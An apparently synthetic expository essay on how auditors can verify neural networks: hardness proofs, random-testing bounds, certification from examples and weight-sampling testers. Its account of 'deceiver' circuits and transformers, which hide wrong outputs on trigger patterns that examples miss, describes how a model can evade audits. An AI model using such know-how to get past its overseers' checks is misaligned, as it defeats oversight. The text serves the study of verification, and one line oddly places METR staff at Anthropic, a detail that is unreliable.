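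The proof embeds a hard computation in the circuit. Suppose a reader could decide some property that a circuit C has and the constant-0 function lacks. Let g be a function that the reader is too weak to compute, such as whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For any string y, we can build a circuit that computes g(y) from a fixed copy of y, then behaves like C if the answer is 1 and always outputs 0 otherwise. The reader's verdict on this circuit equals g(y). Writing y into the circuit's description takes almost no computation, so the reader could compute g, which contradicts the choice of g.

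The same idea works when the reader is only slightly weaker than the circuit. For example, Chapman and Williams prove that constant-depth readers of a given depth, even very large ones, learn nothing of interest about circuits one level deeper. They also consider circuits that may contain auxiliary inputs and output 1 whenever some setting of those inputs works. For these circuits, the hypothesis for polynomial-size readers is equivalent to the standard conjecture that such readers cannot solve every problem in NP.

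These proofs rely on the reader being unable to work out what the circuit outputs on even one input. A real auditor can run the network on a computer, so the proven versions do not apply. The version that covers such an auditor has been neither proved nor disproved.

For simple kinds of circuit the answer is known, and it depends on the kind. Reading tells more than running for the threshold gate at the start and for the read-once branching program, a flowchart that examines each input bit at most once along any path. A reader can quickly decide whether such a program can ever output 1 by checking whether a path leads from its start to a 1, while an algorithm that only runs the program needs exponentially many runs. Reading has no such advantage for formulas made of AND and OR in which each input appears once. About n² well-chosen runs are enough to reconstruct such a formula completely,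 as Impagliazzo and colleagues point out, so an algorithm limited to runs can also decide anything that a reader can decide efficiently.

### Three hidden gates

Czumaj and Sohler prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network ever outputs 1, and their proof needs only three hidden gates. It relies on PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

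Let the numbers be r₁, …, r_N, with total W. If W is odd, no equal split exists, so assume that W is even. The network has one input xᵢ for each number and one additional input z:

- u₁ = ReLU((r₁x₁ + … + r_N x_N)/W − z/2)
- u₂ = ReLU(z/2 − (r₁x₁ + … + r_N x_N)/W)
- u₃ = ReLU(z)
- output = 1 if u₃/W − u₁ − u₂ > 0, otherwise 0

Setting xᵢ to 1 puts the number rᵢ in the first group. If z is 0, u₃ is 0 and the other gates can only lower the sum, so the output is 0. If z is 1, u₁ + u₂ measures how far the first group's share of the total is from one-half. When the split is equal, u₁ and u₂ are both 0 and u₃ makes the sum positive. When it is unequal, the two group sums differ by at least 2 because their total is even, so u₁ + u₂ is at least 1/W, which cancels u₃'s contribution. So the network outputs 1 on some input exactly when an equal split exists.

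For the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2, the total is 8. Choosing 3 and 1 gives a share of exactly one-half, and the final sum is 1/8, so the network outputs 1. Choosing 3 and 2 gives a share of 5/8, so u₁ is 1/8, the final sum is 0 and the network outputs 0. The numbers 5, 1, 1 and 1 also total 8, but no group of them adds up to 4, so the network never outputs 1.

For a list of 100 numbers, the network has 306 weights. An auditor can read all of them quickly but, as far as anyone knows, may still face an impractically long computation.

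The difficulty depends on weights with many digits. If the numbers are small, an auditor can go through the list and record every sum that some group of the numbers so far can reach. With 100 numbers below 1,000, the total is below 100,000, so this takes at most about ten million steps. With 100 numbers of 30 digits each, there may be far too many sums to record. Trained networks usually store each weight in two bytes or fewer, which is far too few to represent a 30-digit number exactly.

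Even with coarse weights, a network can be hard to check once it may have more gates, because it can encode a 3-SAT problem. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some input satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The gate h₁ from the three-input example, ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃), gives 1 exactly when this clause fails. A network can encode the full list with one such gate per clause, each with a negative output weight, and one more gate that contributes a small positive amount whenever an additional input x₀ is 1. The final sum is positive only if x₀ is 1 and no clause fails. (Clauses with a different number of "nots" need a constant in their gates, which x₀ can supply.) Deciding whether this network ever outputs 1 is as hard as 3-SAT, even though, after halving the first-layer weights, it needs only the four weight values −1, −½, 0 and ½.

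Both constructions are worst cases. A trained network may be much easier to analyse, or its developer may supply a proof that an auditor can check.

### How many random inputs are enough

Running the network at least has a predictable price if the auditor can tolerate a few failures. The reasoning that gave 299 clean runs for a 1% failure rate works for any tolerance. If a network breaks a rule on more than a δ-fraction of inputs, k independent random runs all miss the failures with probability less than (1 − δ)^k. The auditor wants this to be at most λ, the acceptable risk of a wrong clean verdict. Since 1 − δ is at most e^(−δ), the following number of runs is enough:

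k = ln(1/λ)/δ

For δ = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.05, this comes to about 3 million runs. Lowering λ to 0.001 for more confidence raises the number only to about 6.9 million, but making δ a thousand times smaller for more precision requires a thousand times as many runs.

As before, neither the size of the network nor the circuit complexity of its function matters, so a size bound does not help this kind of test when the network is fixed. The drawback is that the test allows exceptions, and there can be many of them. With 100 binary input variables, a network that fails on one input in a million fails on about 10²⁴ inputs.

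The formula assumes that the network was fixed before anyone drew the inputs. If the developer could see the test inputs and then choose a network that passes, 3 million clean runs would prove very little. A bound on the network's size helps because it limits how many networks the developer could have chosen from. If there are M possible functions, the chance that at least one function with a failure rate above δ passes the test is at most M(1 − δ)^k, so (ln M + ln(1/λ))/δ runs are enough to keep that chance to at most λ. A circuit of a million gates with fan-in two takes about 44 million bits to describe, so M is at most 2 to the power of 44 million. With δ and λ as before, the number of runs rises from 3 million to about 30 trillion. It grows only slightly faster than the number of gates.

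### Certifying from examples

In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied whether a size bound could turn a modest number of tests into an exact certificate. If only a limited number of functions have small circuits, a few well-chosen examples might rule out all of them but the right one.

The definition of a certificate requires a target function and a class of functions that the network might compute, such as all functions that depth-2 circuits with at most s gates can compute. A labelled example is an input together with the target's output on it. A set of labelled examples is a certificate if the target is the only function in the class that fits them all, and the certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest such set. An auditor who knows that the network's function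 is in the class can run the network on the examples in a certificate without reading its weights. If every output matches its label, the network computes the target exactly.

The number of examples needed to certify a function depends heavily on the class of possible functions. Suppose the target is the constant-0 function on three bits, and the only alternatives are the three functions that copy one of the inputs. The single example (1, 1, 1), with output 0, rules out all three. If the class also includes the eight functions that output 1 on exactly one input, each example rules out only one of these eight, so the certificate needs all eight possible examples.

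A halving argument shows that some functions do have small certificates. Start with all M functions in the class, pick an input on which they disagree, and keep the smaller group, either those that output 0 or those that output 1. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, so about log₂ M steps leave one function, and the chosen inputs certify it. For circuits of s threshold gates on n inputs, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis bound log₂ M by a constant times s(n + s)². With 10 gates and 100 inputs, that is 121,000 examples, ignoring the constant. The argument guarantees a small certificate only for the function that remains, which may not be one anyone wants to certify.

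Even that guarantee disappears with one additional gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that for any function computed by a threshold circuit of s gates and fixed depth of at least 2, the certificate size in the class with s + 1 gates of the same depth is 2ⁿ. In other words, the examples must cover every possible input. The proof constructs many wrong circuits, which they call deceivers:

1. Choose t of the input bits. They can take 2^t patterns, and each pattern picks out a block of inputs. The blocks do not overlap.
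2. For each pattern, add one threshold gate to the circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the pattern occurs. For (0, 0, 1), this is the gate from the beginning, which checks whether −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ reaches 1.
3. Connect this gate to the output gate with a positive or negative weight so large that it overrides everything else. On its own block the new circuit always gives the same answer, chosen to be wrong on at least half of the block. Everywhere else it computes the original function.
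4. Each example lies in one block, so it can rule out at most one of the 2^t deceivers. A certificate therefore needs at least 2^t examples. With t = n, every block is a single input.

So an auditor who relies on a size bound in this way needs the bound to equal the minimum number of gates that can compute the target function. If the developer says "at most 1,000 gates" and 999 would have been enough, no set of examples short of the full truth table can certify that the network computes the function. The claim "never outputs 1" is harder still to certify from examples. A single threshold gate can output 1 on just one input, so even for a one-gate network the examples would have to cover every input, whereas an auditor could check the claim by reading the gate's n + 1 numbers.

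The effect is a little weaker in other kinds of circuit. With AND and OR gates of unlimited fan-in, the construction needs two additional gates and usually one more level of depth. With bounded fan-in, detecting a pattern of t bits takes on the order of t gates, so with k spare gates the number of examples required grows exponentially in k, until k reaches about n. Real networks usually have far more than n spare gates.

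Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of positions, each with its own list of numbers (the residual stream), and attention heads move information between positions. Their construction adds one attention head to the last layer and six numbers to each position's list. Four of these numbers record whether the position matches the trigger pattern, and the other two carry the result to the output. Every function that the smaller architecture computes then needs at least 2^t examples in the larger one, for any t up to the input length. The theorem applies to an idealized transformer in which each head attends only to the positions with the highest score and averages them, whereas ordinary transformers spread their attention more smoothly.

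A certificate that allows the network at most a fixed number of mistakes, or a number polynomial in n, still needs exponentially many examples. If the network may fail on a fixed fraction of inputs, a number of examples proportional to log M is enough, as with random testing, but that fraction contains exponentially many inputs.

The deceivers in the proof are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for natural ones. They trained small transformers to accept two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum only if the sum was correct. During training, the models also received the correct intermediate steps. There were 150 models for each of three values of n, and each model had to pass two checks without error, each on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For every pair, the checks included the correct sum and every version of it with one bit wrong. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then tested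 the models on all the pairs held out from training, with the same kinds of proposed sum.

Of the 150 models, 1 made errors on the held-out pairs with 8-bit numbers, 10 did with 10-bit numbers, and 44 did with 12-bit numbers. The errors were rare. At 10 bits, the faulty models made a median of 5 errors each on a test set of about 3.1 million examples. No two of these ten models failed on the same example, so an auditor would need at least ten examples to expose them all, and ten would be enough if the auditor knew which to choose. An auditor who drew examples at random would need 3,010,601 of them, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

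These are small models on one arithmetic task, and most of them made no errors on the test set. But nobody planted the faults, and models that had passed the same checks were wrong in different places. This is some evidence that the problem in the proof also arises in ordinary training, although it does not show that trained networks have close to 2ⁿ different ways to be wrong. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training favours functions that are easier to certify.

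They also tried to make the search more efficient by testing only the correct sums and those with an error in one of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this cut the test set to a third and kept about 90% of the inputs on which models failed. At 12 bits, however, one faulty model had no errors in the smaller set, so testing on that set could not have exposed it. Choosing inputs this way helps only if the auditor has guessed correctly where the failures are. Reading the network sometimes avoids the need to guess. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that almost never fail on random inputs, but that an auditor can reject by reading a small random sample of gates.

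## Sampling gates to test a network with one hidden layer

Czumaj and Sohler designed a tester that judges whether a network always outputs 0 by reading only the weights among a random sample of its inputs and gates. With high probability, the tester must accept any network that always outputs 0, but it only has to reject networks that could not be made to do so by changing a small share of their weights.

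The networks have the same form as the three-input example, but with n inputs and m hidden gates. If aᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden gate j, and wⱼ is the output weight of gate j, the final sum on an input x is

F(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ)

No weight exceeds 1, so a hidden gate can't output more than n, and F(x) always lies between −nm and nm. It therefore makes sense to express the margins in the proof as fractions of nm.

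### What "far" means

The definition has two tolerances, ε for the weights and δ for the inputs. A network is (ε, δ)-close to always outputting 0 if changing at most εnm first-layer weights and at most εm output weights can make it output 1 on at most a δ-fraction of inputs. Otherwise it is (ε, δ)-far. Each layer has its own allowance because there are so few output weights. With a thousand inputs and a thousand hidden gates, 1% of all the weights is 10,010, so a single shared allowance would be enough to change all thousand output weights.

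The altered network from the three-input example outputs 1 on one input in eight, which is too many if δ = 0.1. It has six first-layer weights and two output weights. With ε = 0.2, we may change one first-layer weight and no output weights. We can therefore raise the weight from x₃ to h₂ back to 1, so the network is close. With ε = 0.1, we may change no weights in either layer, so the same network is far.

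In larger networks, the opponent's trick from the adversary argument no longer works under this definition. A network whose output weights are all 0 except for one positive weight can output 1 on all but one of its inputs, but setting that weight to 0 repairs it. The network is therefore close whenever ε is at least 1/m, so the tester is allowed to accept it.

A network with every weight set to 1 is far at any size. On an input with k ones, F(x) is km. Changing a first-layer weight lowers F(x) by at most 2, and changing an output weight lowers it by at most 2k. With ε = 0.1, all the permitted changes together lower it by at most 0.2nm + 0.2km, so F(x) stays positive whenever more than a quarter of the inputs are 1. With 20 inputs, this is true of about 98% of input patterns, so the network is far even for δ = 0.9.

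At ε = ½, no network with an even number of hidden gates is far. You can take any half of the hidden gates and set their output weights to −1 and all their incoming weights to 1, and they will subtract at least as much as the other half can add. An ε of 0.1 is a fifth of the value at which no such network is far.

### The algorithm

The auditor chooses ε and an acceptable probability of error, λ. The tester then works as follows:

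1. Choose s of the n inputs and t of the m hidden gates at random, without repeats.
2. Read the st weights between them and the t output weights of the chosen gates.
3. Go through all 2^s settings of the chosen inputs, with every other input at 0. For each setting, compute the final sum using only the chosen gates.
4. Multiply that sum by nm/(st), to make up for the inputs and gates left out, and subtract εnm/16.
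5. If the result is positive for any setting, reject the network. Otherwise accept it.

As an example, an auditor samples 10 inputs and 20 gates from a network with n = m = 1,000, using ε = 0.1. The sample is far too small for the guarantee, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The scaling factor is 5,000 and the amount to subtract is 6,250. If the network's weights are all 1, setting the ten sampled inputs to 1 gives each sampled gate a value of 10. The sampled sum is 200, which scales up to 1,000,000. The result is still positive after the subtraction, so the tester rejects. If the output weights are all −1 instead, no setting of the inputs gives a positive result, so the tester accepts.

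The subtraction is meant for networks that obey the rule only narrowly. Suppose all the first-layer weights are 1, half of the output weights are 1 and the other half are −1. The two halves always cancel, so the network never outputs 1, but a random sample of 20 gates usually doesn't split evenly. With 11 positive gates and 9 negative ones, the sampled sum can reach 20, which scales up to 100,000. Subtracting 6,250 still leaves a positive number, so the tester rejects a network that obeys the rule.

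A larger sample reduces this imbalance. For the tester to accept, the surplus of positive gates must be at most ε/16 of the sample, or about 0.6% at ε = 0.1. When the network is much larger than the sample, meeting this limit with 90% probability takes a sample of about 42,000 gates. This simple network therefore sets a lower bound on the sample size the algorithm needs at this ε.

A second version of the tester checks whether the network computes the OR function, which outputs 1 on every input except all zeros. This is the closest a network of this kind can come to always outputting 1, because it always outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. The auditor adds εnm/16 instead of subtracting it and rejects if any setting gives a negative result. The sample sizes are the same.

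### Why the tester rejects far networks

Czumaj and Sohler first prove that a far network exceeds the threshold by a wide margin on at least one input, with F(x) > εnm/8. For contradiction, they suppose that F(x) is at most εnm/8 on every input.

If the network has fewer than ⌊εm⌋ positive output weights, changing them all to 0 makes it always output 0, so it was already close to a network that always outputs 0. Otherwise, we choose ⌊εm⌋ hidden gates with positive output weights and set their output weights to −1 and all their incoming weights to 1. This changes no more than the permitted share of weights in either layer. Each of these gates previously added zero or more to the final sum, and now subtracts k on an input with k ones.

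At most an e^(−n/16)-fraction of inputs have n/4 or fewer ones. On all other inputs, the changes lower the final sum by at least εnm/8, which brings it to 0 or below. The changed network therefore outputs 1 on at most an e^(−n/16)-fraction of inputs. If δ ≥ e^(−n/16), the original network was close, which contradicts the assumption that it was far.

With n = m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the changes affect 100 gates. The final sum was at most 12,500 by assumption, and the changes lower it by more than 25,000 for an input with more than 250 ones.

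The next step is to show that a random sample preserves most of this margin, using a standard result in probability called Hoeffding's bound. If you draw t numbers at random from a list of numbers between −1 and 1, the sample average differs from the average of the full list by more than d with probability at most 2e^(−td²/2). This bound doesn't depend on the length of the list. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

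Fix one bad input, x₀, on which F is above εnm/8. Each of the m hidden gates contributes between −n and n to F(x₀), so dividing the contributions by n gives m numbers between −1 and 1. The sampled gates estimate the average of these numbers. If the number of sampled gates, t, is at least 2048·ln(4/λ)/ε², the resulting estimate of F(x₀) is off by more than εnm/32 with probability at most λ/2. For ε = λ = 0.1, this requires sampling about 755,000 gates.

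The auditor reads only some of the wires into those gates, so the bound applies again, this time to the inputs. The s sampled inputs give an estimate of the sum arriving at each sampled gate. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, and neither does multiplying by an output weight between −1 and 1, so small errors at the gates remain small at the output. All t estimates have to be accurate at once, so s must be at least 2048·ln(4t/λ)/ε², which grows slowly with t. For 755,000 sampled gates, that is about 3.5 million inputs. Sampling the inputs adds at most another εnm/32 to the error, except with probability λ/2.

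Therefore, with probability at least 1 − λ, the scaled sum for x₀ is above εnm/8 − εnm/16 = εnm/16. It is still positive after the subtraction, so the tester rejects. The auditor doesn't need to know x₀, because one of the 2^s settings agrees with x₀ on the sampled inputs.

### Why the tester accepts constant networks

The tester can wrongly reject a network that always outputs 0. The tester tries 2^s settings, and an unlucky sample on any one of them would make it reject.

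A direct proof would show that the sampled network stays close to the full one on all 2ⁿ inputs, but the sample would then have to grow with n. Czumaj and Sohler avoid this by treating the sampled inputs as fixed. Each setting of them that the tester tries, with the remaining inputs at 0, is also an input to the full network. The full network outputs 0 on it, so its final sum there is at most 0. Therefore only the choice of gates can cause a false alarm, not the omission of the other inputs.

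For a single setting, Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of a false alarm to 2e^(−ε²t/512). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the total over all settings is at most 2^s times as large. To keep that total below λ, the auditor needs

t ≥ 512·ln(2^(s+1)/λ)/ε²

which is roughly 355s/ε². This requirement makes the sample of gates enormous. For ε = λ = 0.1, fewer than a million gates were enough to catch a far network, but protecting constant networks against false alarms takes more than 35,000 gates for every input sampled.

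Since s grows as 1/ε² and t as s/ε², the number of weights grows as 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithms. The theorem states the number of weight queries as

O(ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶)

This depends on neither n nor m. It holds when ε is between 1/m and ½, λ is between 0 and ½, and δ is at least e^(−n/16). Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the number of reads by about 85, while lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies it by only 4.

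The formula does not include δ, the tolerance on inputs, which determines how many runs random testing needs. With a thousand inputs, the smallest δ that the theorem permits is about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, and random testing at that level would take about 3 × 10²⁷ runs. The sampling tester reads the same number of weights for that δ as for δ = 0.1. But the two tests give different guarantees, because the sampling tester can also accept a network that fails often if a few changes would repair it.

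### The sample sizes in numbers

The algorithm as published uses these sample sizes, rounded up:

- s = 2²⁰·ln(1/(ελ))/ε²
- t = 2³⁰·ln(1/(ελ))/ε⁴

For ε = λ = 0.1, the logarithm is ln 100, about 4.6. The number of inputs is about 1.05 million × 100 × 4.6, or 4.8 × 10⁸. The number of hidden gates is about 1.07 billion × 10,000 × 4.6, or 4.9 × 10¹³. The auditor would have to read about 2.4 × 10²² weights.

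Czumaj and Sohler say that they did not optimize these constants, and their proof works with much smaller ones. It needs only the conditions in the previous two sections, which for ε = λ = 0.1 become s ≥ 204,800·ln(40t) and t ≈ 35,500s. Solving these together gives 6.1 million inputs and 2.2 × 10¹¹ gates.

These numbers are still far larger than the width of any layer in a current model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model with 1.6 trillion weights. Each of its layers uses 7,168 numbers for each position in the text. The part of a layer that most resembles a network with one hidden layer is split into 385 blocks, called experts, with 3,072 gates each, or about 1.2 million gates in total. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 898 experts of the same size, or about 2.8 million gates in a layer. Kimi (2026) describes that model as the first open model to reach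 2.8 trillion weights.

| | Inputs | Hidden gates | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, published constants | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Sample, constants from the proof | 6.1 × 10⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 per layer | 1.2 × 10⁶ per layer | 1.6 × 10¹² in all |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 per layer | 2.8 × 10⁶ per layer | 2.8 × 10¹² in all |

The comparison is only about width. The experts in these models do not use plain ReLU, their inputs are not 0s and 1s, and most experts are inactive for any given piece of text. Even if one of these layers fit the theorem exactly, the sample would be larger than the layer, so the auditor would do better to read the whole layer. With the constants from the proof, the auditor would read less than the whole network only if it had hundreds of thousands of times as many weights as Kimi K3.

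If the auditor keeps all 7,168 inputs and samples only the gates, the union bound has to cover 2⁷¹⁶⁸ input settings, and the sample comes to about 250 million gates for ε = 0.1. A larger ε would reduce the sample, but ε would have to be about 0.96 to bring it below 2.8 million gates. The theorem covers only values of ε up to ½, where every network counts as close.

Better constants would help somewhat. The proof assumes only that a typical input has more than n/4 ones, but nearly all inputs have close to n/2. It also allows for rounding down to cut εm by as much as half, but rounding hardly changes εm when m is large. Tightening both estimates would give a far network an input with F(x) close to εnm/2, about four times the margin in the proof. By my rough calculation from the same conditions, the sample for ε = λ = 0.1 would shrink to about 300,000 inputs and 700 million gates. The auditor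 would then read over 99.9% fewer weights, but still about 75 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

### The time to search the settings

After reading the sample, the auditor must still search the 2^s settings. The number of settings doesn't depend on the size of the network, but when s is 6.1 million, that number has about 1.8 million digits. A cleverer search might skip most of them, but the exact problem is NP-hard even with three hidden gates, so there is probably no fast method that works for every sample.

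Such a gap between reading and computing is common in property testing. Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, prove without unproved assumptions that some properties need few queries but much more computing time. They also give a natural example, estimating to within ε how far a function is from the nearest one that a single threshold gate can compute on d real-valued inputs. This takes on the order of d/ε² queries. Under a standard conjecture about finding k numbers in a list that add up to a target, it also takes at least about (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) steps when d is odd. For d = 9 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 90,000 queries and ten billion steps. These testers query a function's values rather than a network's weights, so the result doesn't settle how long the search over settings must take.

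### A network that random inputs almost never expose

Czumaj and Sohler also construct a network that shows what reading gates can achieve when random runs fail. Here is a version with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden gates:

- The first group has 300 inputs and 300 hidden gates. Every weight between them is 1, and the gates have output weight 1.
- The second group has 600 inputs and 600 hidden gates. Every weight between them is 1, and the gates have output weight −1.
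- All other weights are 0.

Each 1 in the first group of inputs adds 300 to the final sum, and each 1 in the second group subtracts 600. The network therefore outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many 1s as the second. A random input has about 150 ones in the first group and about 300 in the second, so it falls far short of this condition. At most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all inputs meet it, so an auditor testing random inputs would need more than 10¹⁶ runs on average to find one.

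Now suppose the auditor samples 20 inputs and 20 gates, reading 420 of the network's 1,001,000 weights. About six of the inputs and six of the gates will belong to the first group. One of each is enough for the tester to get a positive sum, by setting that input to 1 and the other inputs to 0. The sample will have no such input or no such gate less than 0.2% of the time. A computer can search all of the roughly one million settings of 20 inputs almost instantly.

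In the general construction, the first group has 10√ε·n inputs and as many gates, the second group is twice as large, and ε is a small constant. The network outputs 1 on at most an e^(−1.25√ε·n) share of inputs, so the expected number of random runs needed to see a 1 grows exponentially with n. The network is still far from always outputting 0. The permitted weight changes can shift the final sum by at most 4εn², but the sum is at least 30εn² on inputs with at least half of the first group set to 1 and at most a twentieth of the second. These inputs make up at least a 2^(−16√ε·n−1) share of all inputs, which is more than the δ in the theorem when ε is below 2⁻¹⁶ and n is not very small. The tester therefore rejects the network with probability at least 1 − λ, after a number of reads that stays the same as n grows.

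This guarantee is even less practical than the previous one. At ε = 2⁻¹⁶ and λ = 0.1, the proof's conditions require about 6 × 10¹⁴ inputs and 9 × 10²⁶ gates. The sample of 20 inputs and 20 gates works on the smaller network because that network is easy to detect, but it does not protect against false alarms. On the harmless network in which half of the gates cancel the other half, a sample of 20 gates contains more positive gates than negative ones about 41% of the time, and the tester then rejects the network.

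An auditor who can also run the network can check for false alarms with little computation. Each rejection comes with a particular setting of the sampled inputs, and the auditor can run the full network on that setting with the other inputs at 0. In the network with two groups, an input with a few 1s in the first group and none in the second makes the full network output 1, which proves the violation. In the harmless network, the same check gives 0. The small sample therefore helps the auditor find inputs worth trying, although finding no violation in the sample still certifies very little.

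The construction is also a fairly weak argument for reading the weights instead of running the network, because it defeats only one way of choosing inputs. An auditor who set one random input to 1 and the rest to 0 would pick from the first group 30% of the time, and so would catch the network after about three runs. Something similar holds for every far network. If the second step of the proof is applied to all m gates instead of a sample, it shows that the full network probably outputs 1 on some input whose 1s all lie in a random set of positions. The size of that set grows only with the logarithm of m. Finding the right input within the set may still take an exponential search, but the auditor could do it by running the network, without reading any weights.

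Random runs also catch some networks that the sampling tester misses, such as the network in the adversary argument that has one positive output weight. The tester probably won't read that weight. Even if it does, one gate adds at most nm/t to the scaled sum. When the sample has more than 16/ε gates (160 for ε = 0.1), this is less than the amount the tester subtracts.

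## Structural assumptions that let a part stand for the whole

In the adversary argument, an unread weight could have any value between −1 and 1. If the auditor knows something about the network's structure, many of those values may be impossible or make no difference, so reading part of the network may be enough. But someone has to establish that the network has this structure, which can take as much reading as the assumption saves.

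### Following the wires back

The simplest such assumption is locality, which means that every gate has at most k incoming wires and no path from an input to the output is longer than d wires. The output gate depends directly on at most k gates, and each of those on at most k more, so an auditor who follows the wires back from the output reaches at most 1 + k + … + k^(d−1) gates and k^d inputs. For k = 2 and d = 3, that is seven gates and eight inputs, even in a circuit with a billion gates. The other gates have no path to this output, so they can't affect it. The auditor can try all 256 settings of the eight inputs and certify the output exactly.

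In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks that come close to this case. Each network has three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and every gate takes two bits and computes one of the 16 possible functions of them. The wiring is random, and training changes only which function each gate computes. An auditor can therefore confirm k and d from the list of wires, without knowing anything about the training.

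Each bit in the final layer depends on at most seven gates, but the network's decision depends on many such bits. The networks classify people, for example by income or credit risk. Each class has its own block of gates in the final layer, and the network picks the class whose block outputs the most 1s. If the final layer has 300 gates, following the wires back from all of them can lead to all 900 gates in the network, so a single counting step with a high fan-in is enough to make locality useless for this decision.

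Kresse and colleagues analysed whole networks with a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. One of their claims was about fairness: if two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender, and the network classifies one of them with confidence above some threshold, it must put the other in the same class. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the final layer. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and only a pair that violates the claim can satisfy it. If the solver proves that nothing satisfies the formula, the claim holds for every possible pair of people.

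For two of the networks, one of them among the largest, every query about a fixed threshold took less than ten seconds. Finding the lowest safe threshold was harder, and on a German credit dataset, most networks with more than 100 gates per layer exceeded the eight-hour limit. Enlarging the final layer increased the solving time a lot, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect, which suggests that the counting step causes much of the difficulty. The networks had at most 900 gates to read, so the difficulty was entirely in computing time.

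Locality also restricts what a network can do. With two-input gates, an output that depends on all of 1,000 inputs needs a depth of at least 10, and the auditor then has to read about a thousand gates. In a fully connected network, tracing any gate back one step already reaches the whole previous layer. Checking k and d takes no weight queries, but it requires access to the wiring, which a developer may withhold. METR's staff at Anthropic, who have no access to the architecture, would have to trust the company's figures for both.

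### Averages and decisive gates

An auditor of a wide network might hope that many gates contribute to the output and none matters much. Suppose the output is the average of m terms, one per hidden gate, each between −1 and 1. For any fixed input, Hoeffding's bound, which the sampling tester also relies on, then guarantees with 95% confidence that the average of 738 randomly sampled terms is within 0.1 of the output.

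A sample of gates can misrepresent the whole network when one gate dominates the average. If all but one of a million gates contribute 0 and the last contributes 1,000,000, the average is 1. But a sample of 738 gates misses that last gate more than 99.9% of the time, and the auditor then estimates an average of 0. Limiting how much each gate can contribute rules out this case. The average must also be some distance from the threshold where the verdict changes, because otherwise even a tiny contribution can decide the verdict.

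The adversary argument implies that someone has to read every weight to establish the limit on each term, unless the network's file format already guarantees the limit because it cannot store a larger number.

Some trained language models depend critically on a few individual weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms this for two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. An auditor cannot reliably find these critical weights by looking for the largest ones. In another model, Gemma-2-9B-it, setting the largest weights to 0 did no harm. The location of a critical weight depends on which activations are unusually large when the model runs, so an auditor who only reads weights may not recognize one.

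### Limiting what the unread part can do

An auditor can also skip gates that are too weak to change the verdict. Suppose an output gate gives 1 only if its sum exceeds 5, and the auditor has read enough to know that 100 of the hidden gates never contribute more than 2 in total. The other 900 would then have to contribute more than 3. If each of them outputs at most 2, and the absolute values of their output weights add up to 1.2, they contribute at most 2.4. The sum never exceeds 4.4, so the network never outputs 1. If the absolute values add up to 1.6, the limit is 3.2, which is above 3, so the auditor has to read on even though the network may never output 1.

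The total of the absolute values is a norm, a single number that measures the size of a list of weights. The limit on what the unread gates can contribute comes mostly from this norm. If the auditor knew only that no weight exceeds 1, the unread gates could contribute as much as 1,800.

Calculating a norm requires every weight, so this assumption may not reduce the number of weight queries. It does let the auditor skip the slower work of finding out what the gates do, since a computer can add up a billion numbers in seconds. A developer can also build the limit into the network by having the program divide each layer's weights by their norm whenever it runs. The auditor can then check the program instead of the weights.

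The limit on the error grows with depth. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose that ignoring part of the first layer causes an error of at most 0.01, and that every later layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2. After eight more layers, the error could be 2.56, which is within a margin of 3, but after nine it could be 5.12. Even with a constant of 1.1, the limit reaches about 138 after 100 layers.

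Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can also greatly overestimate how much an error can grow. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the pair doesn't enlarge any error. But each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the calculated bound on error growth quadruples with every pair, reaching about a millionfold after ten pairs.

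Verification tools often use a more refined method, bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each gate from the ranges of the gates before it. Kresse and colleagues call such methods efficient but incomplete. In the three-input network from the beginning, for example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 3, so the method gives h₁ − h₂ a range of −3 to 1. Because this range includes positive numbers, the method cannot certify that the network never outputs 1. It treats the two gates separately, so it does not account for h₂ always cancelling h₁.

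### Fewer numbers to read

A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand gates has a million weights, but there may be a much shorter description of them:

- If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero (sparsity), the auditor needs 1,000 values and their positions.
- If the matrix of weights is the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix (low rank), 20,000 numbers are enough.
- If the layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image (repeated weights), the auditor only needs to read the filter, which might have nine weights.

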